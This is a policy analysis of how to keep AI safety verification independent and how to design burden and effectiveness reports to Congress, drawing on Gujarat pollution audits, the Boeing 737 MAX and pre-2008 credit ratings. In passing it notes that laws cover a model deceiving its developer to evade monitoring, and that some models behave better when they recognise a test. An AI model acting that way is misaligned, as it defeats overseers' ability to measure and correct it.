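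About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. The fall was clear for water pollution, but for air pollution it was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extreme readings affected the average, and capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimated difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

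Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized their timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, plants could still choose a lenient auditor even if payment were central, and randomly assigned auditors couldn't do the work without an adequate fee. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and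 a benefit of $7,300.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted the random assignment of auditors to plants across the state. According to J-PAL, software now makes the matches, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose, and the plants pay a fixed fee.

### How much of this applies to AI

Conflicts of interest are probably the closest parallel between IVOs and Gujarat's pollution auditors, because an IVO that wants its contract renewed has the same reason to please its client. How often IVOs would give in to that pressure is unknown. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap, largely interchangeable reports, while a specialist IVO might have more reputation to lose.

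Back-checks, in which a second assessor repeats the first one's work, would work for only part of an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO). A second laboratory can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. A second IVO could rerun a test of whether a model helps users build a biological weapon, provided the developer kept the same version of the model and its safeguards. But an IVO would also have to judge whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest experts could disagree about that. A bonus for agreeing with the second assessor could encourage both to give the conventional answer.

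In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms also worked for the plants, while only a handful of IVOs might serve a handful of developers. Learning how a developer's systems work would take months, so assigning a new IVO every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits of this kind.

Finally, honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst polluters. About 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the study. If an AI developer could ignore an IVO's recommendations without penalty, more honest assessments would inform the government but might not make the models any safer.

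### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Under a program Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected, managed and paid the employees who acted for the FAA. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor.

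In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee, then under Democratic control, reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, so delegation was only part of the problem.

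The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure its representatives were independent enough. But an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegating certification work to manufacturers was effective overall, and that the FAA should improve the system instead of abandoning it. Congress largely took that approach in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual representatives at large manufacturers and prohibited supervisors from interfering with their work.

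An IVO's staff would work for a separate company, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement, but the IVO could still learn of a danger and not report it. It would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier conclusion no longer held, but it could avoid this duty by never formally deciding. An auditor should therefore compare the IVO's test results and internal messages with its reports, looking for dangers that its staff discussed but left out.

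### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies failed as independent checks before the 2008 financial crisis, even though they were separate companies. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose the agencies and paid them for ratings, and a bank could go to another agency if one was too strict. Investors and bank regulators relied on the ratings.

Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. It blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, the pursuit of market share, a lack of resources and weak public oversight. A Senate investigation the same year found that credit rating agencies had weakened their standards as they competed for business. Courts had also often protected the agencies by treating their ratings as opinions.

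In 2008, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the three largest credit rating agencies and found problems much like those GAO later found at the bank regulators. The agencies didn't always record why a rating departed from their models. Their rules barred analysts from fee discussions but still let some key people in the rating process take part.

This evidence doesn't prove that payment by the banks caused every bad rating, since many investors without that conflict also misjudged the housing market. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues examined the effect of payment more directly by comparing an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

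### Tests of an IVO's independence

GAO's proposed yearly report would cover threats to IVOs' independence, but the bill doesn't say how to measure those threats. The tests below are suggestions based on these cases.

| Test | What to calculate | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one client | Largest client's fees ÷ the IVO's total revenue | The largest client gets milder reports than others with similar faults | A new IVO has only one client |
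| Switching | Share of developers that change IVOs after critical reports, compared with after favorable ones | Developers switch after criticism, and the next IVO is milder | The first IVO did poor work or charged too much |
| Repeat assessment | Differences between two bodies' findings on the same model version | The developer's chosen IVO is nearly always milder | The second body had better tools |
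| Staff moves | Departing assessors who join a developer they assessed ÷ all departing assessors | Their last reports on that developer were unusually mild | Few other employers need their skills |
| Fee level | The fee ÷ the estimated cost of the required tests | The fee can't cover the work | Automation has made testing cheaper |
| Market concentration | The sum of the squares of the IVOs' market shares | The regulator tolerates bad work by a large IVO | The market is too small for many specialists |

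Accounting rules can serve as a benchmark for financial dependence on a client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards if a publicly traded client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. After five such years, the firm generally has to give up the client. An IVO with fewer than seven clients, all paying equal fees, and no other income would get more than 15% of its fees from each one, so the Under Secretary would have to allow a higher share or protect the IVO's independence another way.

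It is easy to count how often developers switch IVOs, but the count can mislead. Suppose that over several years developers changed IVOs after four of ten critical reports but only two of 30 favorable ones. The gap between 40% and 7% would justify reading the files, especially if the new IVOs had dropped their predecessors' objections. But if every IVO were already lenient, developers would have no reason to switch, so a market with no switching could be either healthy or completely captured.

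A repeat assessment is the most informative of these tests because it checks the IVO's work directly. The July text would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and doesn't require the same IVO to do it. But a captured Under Secretary could choose not to use this power. Congress could require repeats of a random fifth of all assessments, as in Gujarat, by assessors who hadn't seen the first report. If the second assessors were stricter about as often as they were more lenient, the differences would probably reflect honest disagreement.

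### A market with three firms

Suppose three IVOs hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares: 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Three equal firms would score 3,333, so most of the total comes from having only three firms.

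With an index of 3,800, the largest IVO would be hard to replace. Suppose it holds five of the market's ten equal contracts. If the Under Secretary revoked its license, the other two IVOs would have to double their combined workload, so even an honest regulator might hesitate to do it. The shortage of IVOs could also hurt a developer that grew into the top tier after the system was running. It could have as little as 90 days to retain an IVO, and could be fined if all three were too busy to assess it.

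But the index doesn't show that the IVOs are lenient, or that developers control them. It can even point the wrong way, as these three versions of the ten-contract market show, assuming the IVOs have no other income:

| Market | Concentration index | Share of an IVO's revenue from one client |
|---|---|---|
| One IVO with ten clients | 10,000 | 10% |
| Three IVOs with five, three and two clients | 3,800 | 20%, 33% and 50% |
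| Ten IVOs with one client each | 1,000 | 100% |

In the market with the most IVOs, each IVO would lose all its income if it upset its client, even though this market looks the most competitive. An IVO that served the whole market could easily withstand losing a client, but the regulator would find it very hard to close. In the three-firm market, an audit office worried about pressure from developers should start with the smallest IVO, while one worried about a timid regulator should start with the largest. Duflo and colleagues note that concentrated markets can give auditors a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but that recent US history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

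### Who should choose and pay the verifiers

Fathom wants licensed IVOs to compete. It argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, that competing IVOs would keep improving their methods, and that the government could revoke the licenses of those whose work failed. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises the bill for licensing IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The idea appeared earlier in work on "regulatory markets". In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want and require AI companies to buy services from licensed private regulators.

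IVOs might compete to be lenient, as the rating agencies did. Even amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that favors competition, concedes that developers might shop for an agreeable evaluator. It proposes disclosing conflicts of interest, testing the assessors periodically and requiring written reasons for important decisions. It also proposes that IVOs publish their waiting times and that developers be able to take valid evidence to a new IVO. Being able to transfer evidence would help a developer leave a slow or unfair IVO, but it would also make it easier to leave a strict one.

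Supporters of competition can reply that an IVO risks its license if it misses a danger. *Both eyes open* used game theory to study a similar incentive and recommended rewarding private regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior they should have caught. The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule works roughly this way, but somebody has to discover what the IVO missed. Without repeat assessments, that might happen only after a disaster, and until then the lenient IVO would keep winning clients.

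Pooled funding would weaken the financial tie between developers and IVOs. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, which would pay the IVOs at set rates. The accounting profession's former watchdog, the Public Oversight Board, shows the risk of voluntary funding. In 2000 the profession cut off money for the board's reviews of auditors' independence. An account quoted by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, lists the cut-off among the reasons the board later voted to disband, although the immediate trigger was that the SEC had negotiated a new system without it. In 2002 Congress replaced the board with one funded by compulsory fees.

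A central fund gives power to whoever runs it, and a captured or hostile official could withhold money from a strict IVO. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the fee formula into law and requiring prompt payment for any completed report, whatever its conclusion. The July text already makes large developers pay registration fees, so the government would have a way to collect the money. Pooling would still do little to make IVOs independent if developers could choose and dismiss them, because each IVO would depend on developers for its next contract.

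Assignment by the regulator would fix that. The Senate voted for a version of this in 2010, with a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final financial reform law required only a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. A captured regulator could still send its favorite developer the gentlest IVO. A lottery run by software, as in Gujarat, would remove most of that discretion. It would work less well with three IVOs, since conflicts of interest might leave only one or two in the draw for a given developer, and the regulator could still influence the result by deciding who was eligible.

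Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review AI models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his argument that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In November he and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The pending bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing it.

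Government review removes the IVO's commercial conflict of interest, but it concentrates the work in an agency that developers or politicians could also capture. The NSA's secrecy would make an audit harder. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so a staff shortage could have the same effect as a favorable decision. Supporters can answer that assessing some dangers, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, requires classified knowledge that few private assessors will have.

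The Gujarat results support assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally rather than letting developers choose them, though nobody has tried this on AI. Government testers could then repeat a random sample of the IVOs' assessments and handle the classified tests themselves. That would require far fewer government experts than reviewing every model, and GAO would have two independent sets of findings to compare.

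## Designing burden and effectiveness reports to Congress

Congress would learn from honest audits whether developers follow the safety rules, but not whether the rules are worth having. To judge that, it would also need burden reports, which set out what a rule costs the companies that comply with it and the government that administers it, and effectiveness reports, which set out whether the rule reduces the harm Congress meant it to reduce.

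Capture can bias reports on either burden or effectiveness. A regulator that wanted to loosen the rules for developers could report the costs of those rules in detail and say little about safety. One that wanted to shield the largest developers from competition could report the safety gains and leave out the smaller companies that had given up competing.

### Why one report is not enough

A burden report on its own makes every rule look wasteful because it contains only costs. Suppose rule A costs developers $40 million a year and leads them to fix ten serious faults, while rule B costs $10 million a year and leads them to fix one. A committee that saw only the costs would repeal rule A first, even though rule A costs $4 million per fault fixed and rule B costs $10 million. If the committee saw only the number of faults fixed, it would keep rule A but wouldn't learn that two small developers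 had stopped training frontier models because of the expense.

A low cost can be a sign that a rule has failed. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The predictions were too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three. One reason was that some rules cut pollution by less than regulators expected, so companies had less to pay for. The overestimates alone are therefore not a good reason for Congress to distrust warnings about cost. Congress also needs effectiveness figures to distinguish these rules from those that met their goals at a low cost.

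The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000 is a federal precedent for reporting burden and effectiveness together. It requires the White House budget office to report to Congress each year on the costs and benefits of federal rules. The reports have often come late, and they rely mostly on estimates that agencies made before the rules took effect. A report on AI rules would need to compare such estimates with what happened afterward.

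### What current laws and bills would report

| Report | Status | What it would cover | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122 of the Great American AI Act draft | Draft | Examples of federal laws and standards that affect AI innovation | Dollar costs, state laws, safety |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly incident report | Pending bill | Incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed, combined and without names | Costs, fixes |
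| FRONTIER Act, semiannual report | Pending bill | Emergency orders and their outcomes | Warnings that led to no order, the cost of suspensions |
| California, yearly from January 2027 | State law | Incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, combined and without names | Costs, fixes |
| New York, yearly from January 2028 | State law | The same for its own office, plus proposed changes to the law | Costs and fixes, unless the office adds them |
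| Illinois, developers' reports and audits | State law | Incidents, risks from internal use and, from 2028, yearly outside audits | The cost of complying |

Section 122 comes closest to a burden report. As Obernolte and Trahan drafted it, GAO would have one year to report on "regulatory impediments to innovation in artificial intelligence systems". It would also evaluate the government's use of AI and recommend ways to speed up innovation. GAO would not have to examine safety risks, although the section's heading includes the words "risks and obstacles".

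It wouldn't produce a good burden report either. GAO would have to give examples of laws that affect innovation, but wouldn't have to estimate what any of them cost. The examples would be of federal laws, so GAO could leave out the state laws that the industry complains about most. GAO would also write the report only once, probably before the draft's own safety rules had been in force long enough to produce data on their costs. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent, since GAO's report under section 7 is about the market for verification organizations.

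The draft did contain part of an effectiveness report. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 321 would have GAO examine whether existing protections for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are sufficient. This is the right kind of question, but it covers only one risk.

The FRONTIER Act's yearly incident report would start by January 1, 2028. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, a developer's risk-prevention mechanisms or national security, among other things. The bill doesn't provide for a confidential version, so Congress would know how many incidents there had been but might not know which developers had them or whether anyone had fixed the cause.

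Its rules on emergency orders are much better. The Commerce Secretary would have to send four congressional committees each order and the reasons for it within three days, and could attach a classified annex. At least twice a year, the Secretary would also report on every order issued, renewed, rescinded or lapsed, and on the outcome of any hearing or lawsuit. But if the Secretary issued no orders, the report would be almost empty, and Congress couldn't tell whether the year had been safe or the Secretary had ignored every warning.

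California will provide the first real example. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first incident report as due on January 1, 2027. According to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, the report goes to the legislature and the governor. Like the FRONTIER Act's version, it covers only incidents that the agency has reviewed. Both measures let the agency leave reports from the public unread, and the total would not include those reports.

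New York's office will have more freedom over what it reports. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets it add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include costs and completed repairs without a new law. The report goes to the legislature's minority leaders as well as its majority leaders, which makes it harder for one party to suppress.

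Reports to Congress could draw on data from Illinois. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. An auditor can compare the two offices' records to check that neither has lost or ignored a report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the yearly audits don't begin until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Incidents and repairs in 2027 could therefore serve as a baseline for judging what the audits add.

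The totals from these reports won't be comparable, because the laws define an incident differently. The FRONTIER Act would count any "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, so the episodes in California's complaint against OpenAI might have produced more than 80 reports. New York and California both require death or bodily injury, so the same episodes might have produced no reports in either state.

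### Counting the burden

Some costs occur once, such as writing a first safety plan or building an incident-reporting system, while others recur, such as audit fees and compliance staff salaries. To combine them, an auditor can spread each one-time cost over the years the plan or system is in use. A $10 million system that lasts five years and costs $3 million a year to run has an average cost of $5 million a year.

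The same fixed cost can be trivial for one company and serious for another. Take a hypothetical $10 million cost for two developers that sit right at the FRONTIER Act's 36-month thresholds:

| Developer | Revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue | AI spending | $10 million as a share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the "large" threshold | $50 million | 20% | $1 billion | 1% |
| At the "very large" threshold | $5 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion | 0.1% |

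The smaller developer's burden is 100 times as heavy as a share of revenue, which supports the argument that safety rules protect incumbents. It is only ten times as heavy as a share of spending. The spending figure seems more realistic for a young AI company, because a developer that can raise $1 billion from investors doesn't have to pay for compliance out of sales. But revenue matters more once investors stop funding it, so a burden report should give both figures. The report should also include the cost of an IVO, which only the very large developer would need.

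A rule's staff cost is the number of people multiplied by the extra hours each person works and their hourly cost. If 12 engineers each spend 400 hours on a safety plan at $200 an hour, the plan costs $960,000. But the rule's cost includes only the hours that the engineers wouldn't have worked without it. New York's legislature found that the major developers had made publishing such plans an industry practice before the law required it. If the engineers would have spent 300 of the 400 hours without the law, the law's cost is $240,000.

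The delay that the FRONTIER Act would cause is easy to exaggerate. The Act generally wouldn't make a developer wait for approval of a new model, and the developer could publish its required report on the day of release. A developer that claimed months of delay would have to show which duty caused it, and the report to Congress should count only the days when the model was otherwise ready. Suppose a model that would earn $2 million a day in profit comes out 30 days late. If its successor still replaces it on the original date, the developer loses up to $60 million. If the successor is also 30 days late, the developer still earns most of that money, but later, unless its customers have gone to a rival.

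New York charges large developers "pro rata shares" of what it costs to administer the law, so a report that added those charges to the companies' costs and the office's whole budget to the government's would count the same money twice. The law doesn't specify what the shares depend on, and equal shares would be hardest on the smallest developer. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the registration system, so taxpayers would presumably pay for licensing IVOs and reviewing incidents.

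The companies that a rule keeps out of the market are the hardest to count, because they never file anything. GAO could interview developers just below a threshold and ask whether they limited a model's size to stay below it. Some would have an interest in saying yes, so their training plans from before the rule would be better evidence than their answers.

### Testing a $600 billion claim

Developers and their trade groups supply many estimates of what AI rules cost, and auditors need a way to check them. One of the largest comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. In November 2025, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which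 Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI.

The first check is whose money the total counts, and here it is all the government's. About 94% is tax revenue from growth that CCIA expects, and the other $39 billion is government savings. The total doesn't include what a developer pays to write a safety plan or hire an auditor, so it doesn't belong in the same column as those costs.

An auditor can then work backward from the estimate. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion in extra output, a little under 1% of what the United States is likely to produce over the decade. For the estimate to be right, state AI laws would have to slow adoption enough to reduce output by that much. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the laws slowed adoption by half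 as much, the tax gain would fall to about $280 billion, assuming it shrinks in proportion.

The claimed saving also depends on the comparison behind it. CCIA's analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or 12%. A failed bill puts little burden on a company beyond the effort of opposing it. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be attributed to the three laws on frontier safety, one of which Illinois hadn't yet passed. Trahan's November rewrite would let state laws that are more protective survive, so it would bring only part of the saving.

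CCIA could still be right that conflicting state laws are expensive. Wider adoption of AI may well be worth trillions of dollars, in which case even a small delay would cost a lot. But an auditor could measure the conflict more directly. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls New York's law "another unique state standard". The auditor could ask a developer for the time records from one incident and see how many hours the second and third reports took. If the developer sent much the same document to all three states, the extra cost was small. Skadden advises companies to consider combining their compliance programs for the three states, which suggests that much of the work overlaps.

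The same approach works for an individual company's estimate. Invoices and time sheets are better evidence than a survey answer, and the figure should agree with what the company tells its investors. An auditor can also compare developers of similar size. If five of them spend between $2 million and $4 million on a yearly audit and the sixth claims $30 million, the auditor should ask the sixth why its figure is so much higher.

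Congress could also require companies and the regulator to state their forecasts and later compare them with what happened. Section 252 of the Great American AI Act draft would do this for jobs. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the Labor Department would publish employment forecasts as ranges, evaluate their accuracy and keep a public archive of the scores. A similar archive for compliance costs would show Congress which trade groups' forecasts had been accurate.

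### Following a rule through to less harm

A safety rule works only if it changes what a developer does, that change makes a model less dangerous, and the lower danger results in less harm. Evidence gets scarcer at each step, so reports tend to cover only the early steps, by counting documents, even though a developer can file every document on time and change nothing else.

Incident reports are useful for the last step only if they come with a measure of how much people used the models. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year when their agents run for one million hours, and 30 the next year, when the agents run for three million. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million hours. Congress needs both numbers because the public still faces more incidents, despite the lower rate.

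Completed repairs are the best evidence that developers have changed what they do. The report should separate repairs that developers say they have finished from those that someone else has checked. Suppose IVOs recommend 50 repairs, developers report completing 45, and IVOs confirm 30. The completion rate is 90% by the developers' count but 60% by the IVOs' count. Neither rate would be reassuring if the IVOs had confirmed only three of the eight most urgent repairs.

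The FRONTIER Act makes the higher figure easier to get because the IVO's opinion would also cover repairs that the developer only "intends to" make. An office that counted those repairs as finished would repeat the FDIC's mistake of marking problems as closed based on a bank's plans.

State reporting is weaker here. In California and New York, a developer that learns more about an incident after its first report "may" file an amended one, so the agency might never find out how much damage the incident did or what the developer changed. New York's office can fix this by regulation, because the law lets it consider requiring information after an incident.

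A tester can find out whether the danger has fallen by running the same test before and after the repair. If 30 of 200 attempts to get past a safeguard succeed before the repair and six of 200 succeed afterward, the success rate has dropped from 15% to 3%. The change in this rate is better evidence of risk than the number of safety plans, though the test covers only the dangers the tester thought of.

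Near misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody gets hurt, can reveal dangers that no tester anticipated. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They realized the mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn other plants, but the warning never reached those plants. In March 1979, much the same sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

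The AI laws would miss many events of this kind. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft counted the "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, even if it did no harm. The July bill dropped that category. Like New York's law, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer judges that first and has a reason to decide that the increase wasn't material.

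A separate system for near misses would probably collect more of them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would also go to any state attorney general who had requested them, who could then sue the developer. That is reasonable for serious incidents, but few companies would volunteer a report of a minor one if it could lead to a lawsuit.

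Congress would also want to know whether an improvement would have happened without the rule. A report could compare very large developers, which would need an IVO, with large ones, which wouldn't. If both groups finished their repairs equally fast before the rule and the very large ones became faster afterward, the IVOs may be the reason. With so few companies in each group, this would suggest an effect but not prove it. Comparing states won't help much, because developers sell the same models in all of them.

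### What three quiet years can show

When catastrophes are rare, a regulator proves very little by pointing out that none has happened since its rule took effect. If catastrophes occur independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. That chance is 5% when *rt* is about 3, so three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one a year. To rule out a rate above one a decade, Congress would have to wait through about 30 years without a catastrophe. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe for AI even over three years.

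A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a rule works. Suppose catastrophes happen once every five years on average without the rule and once every ten with it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is then 55% without the rule and 74% with it. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.35, so a committee that was undecided beforehand should stay close to undecided. Even with this successful rule, there would be a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in three years, so one disaster wouldn't prove that the rule had failed.

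Congress can instead ask how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. The FRONTIER Act and the text from the Illinois General Assembly both set the threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion. A rule that costs $100 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 10 percentage points. For a $100 billion loss, a cut of 0.1 points is enough. Nobody can measure a change that small directly, but experts can examine the repairs and repeat tests and debate whether they plausibly reduce the risk by that much.

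### How good figures mislead

Better reporting can make a successful rule look like a failure. Suppose incidents fall by a quarter in a year, while developers get much better at detecting and reporting them:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 40 | 30 |
| Share that developers detect and report | 25% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 18 |

The official total rises by 80%. An auditor can't see the first two rows but can look for signs of better detection. The most serious incidents are hard to hide, so if their number holds steady or falls while reports of minor ones rise sharply, that suggests better reporting. A fall in the share of incidents that outsiders discover before the developer does also suggests this. If both serious incidents and outside discoveries are rising, the models are probably getting more dangerous.

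A good record of meeting the reporting deadline can hide slow detection. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour deadline would run from when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. A developer with poor monitoring could take months to learn that and still report every incident on time. The report to Congress should therefore give both the time from the start of each incident to its discovery and the time from discovery to reporting.

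Companies may also improve a measured result without achieving what the measure is meant to track. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could get a similarly misleading result without cheating. In the safeguard test above, the success rate fell from 15% to 3%, but the developer may have trained the model on those same 200 attempts. If 24 of 200 new, equally difficult attempts succeeded, the rate would be 12%, and the difference from 15% could be due to chance. Some models can also recognize a test and behave better during it, even if nobody trained them to.

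Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly. But a new test breaks the comparison with earlier years, so they should run the old and new versions together at least once. Changing a definition also breaks the comparison, so if Congress widens the meaning of "critical safety incident", the next report should give the total under both the old and new meanings.

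### A one-page report

The template below is an illustration and doesn't come from any bill. It shows burden and effectiveness figures for the same period together on one page, so that no one can circulate one set without the other.

| Field | Data owner | Frequency | Public part | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and models covered | Regulator | Yearly | Number in each size tier | Names, and companies near a threshold |
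| Company costs and staff hours | Developers, with GAO checking a sample | Yearly | Ranges by tier, as shares of revenue and AI spending | Each developer's figures and records |
| Delay | Developers | Yearly | Median and longest, in days | The model, the cause and the claimed loss |
| Government costs and fees | Regulator's budget office | Yearly | All figures | None |
| Effect on competition | GAO | Every two years | Entries, exits and their main causes | Interviews and training plans |
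| Incidents | Developers and regulator | Twice a year | Number and rate, by severity | Names, and times of start, discovery and report |
| Near misses | A body with no power to punish | Twice a year | Types and lessons | Technical details, without the names of those who reported |
| Corrective actions | IVOs | Twice a year | Number due, claimed and confirmed | Unfinished repairs, by developer |
| Repeat tests | Government testers or a second IVO | Yearly | Range of results before and after | Results by model |
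| Regulator's decisions | Regulator and Justice Department | Yearly | Extensions, penalties and orders | Case list for the auditors |
| Gaps and changes | Regulator, with GAO's comments | Yearly | Missing data and new definitions | Records that somebody withheld |

Who supplies the data matters as much as which fields the report includes. Developers gain if costs look high, and the regulator gains if its rules look effective, so neither should be the final judge of its own figures. Instead of rechecking everything each year, GAO could choose a few figures at random and ask for the records behind them, which would give everyone who supplied data a reason to get it right.

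The public part will have to leave out some details. If a size tier contained only one developer, the tier's total would reveal that company's costs, and if it contained two, each could work out the other's. Those figures should go in the annex, which both the committee's chair and its senior minority member should receive, so that the majority can't quietly set aside a bad result. Details of unfinished repairs will often be sensitive too, because an attacker could use them, but the public part can still give the number of these repairs and how long they have been overdue.

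Some fields will be empty in the first year, especially near misses and repeat tests. The office should print them anyway, with the reason and the date when it expects to have the data. If it removed them, Congress might never notice that nobody was measuring whether the models had become safer.

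## Acting on a finding of capture

GAO can't order a regulator to do anything, so its findings change little unless the agency accepts them or Congress acts. Congress will usually have to choose its response without proof of capture.

### From draft report to follow-up

Before publishing a report, GAO shows the agency a draft and normally allows up to 30 days for comments. The published version includes the agency's letter and GAO's answer to it. A member of Congress who requested the report can hold back its release for up to 30 days. For example, GAO issued its audit of OCC, the national bank regulator, on January 24, 2019, but the public didn't see it until February 25.

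The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* explains that the head of the agency must then reply to Congress in writing. The law, published on govinfo, gives the agency 180 days to tell GAO and the responsible committees what it has done or plans to do. The Commerce Secretary would reply for CAISI, even if GAO had found that the Secretary overruled CAISI's testers to help a developer.

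The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) also requires agencies to keep reporting on open GAO recommendations. An agency's yearly budget justification must give the status of every public GAO recommendation that has been open for at least a year, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's page *GAO-IG Act Reports*. But an agency can comply without revealing much, and GAO found that some called a recommendation "open" or "in progress" without giving details.

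These deadlines are slow for AI. If GAO published an audit on March 1, 2029, the agency's reply would be due by August 28. A yearly status report submitted with the budget in February 2030 would come a few weeks too early to cover the audit, so the first report to cover it might not arrive until February 2031. The developer could have replaced the model several times by then. Congress could set a much shorter deadline for any recommendation about a model still in use.

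GAO checks at least once a year whether agencies have implemented its recommendations. It reports a 78% implementation rate for fiscal year 2026, the latest available, just short of its 80% target. The rate rose from 70% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, but GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains that the measure changed between those years to give agencies five years to act instead of four, so it is unclear how much they have improved. The bank regulators had a slightly higher rate of 84%, or 16 of 19 recommendations, but they had longer to act.

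When an agency is slow to implement recommendations, GAO can send the agency's head a letter listing the most important ones. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* shows how little this can achieve. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, whose head chairs the administration's AI task force, had implemented one of 14 priority recommendations from 2025. GAO removed the priority label from eight others and added one new recommendation, which left six on the list. A committee that looked only at the length of the list would have overestimated the office's progress.

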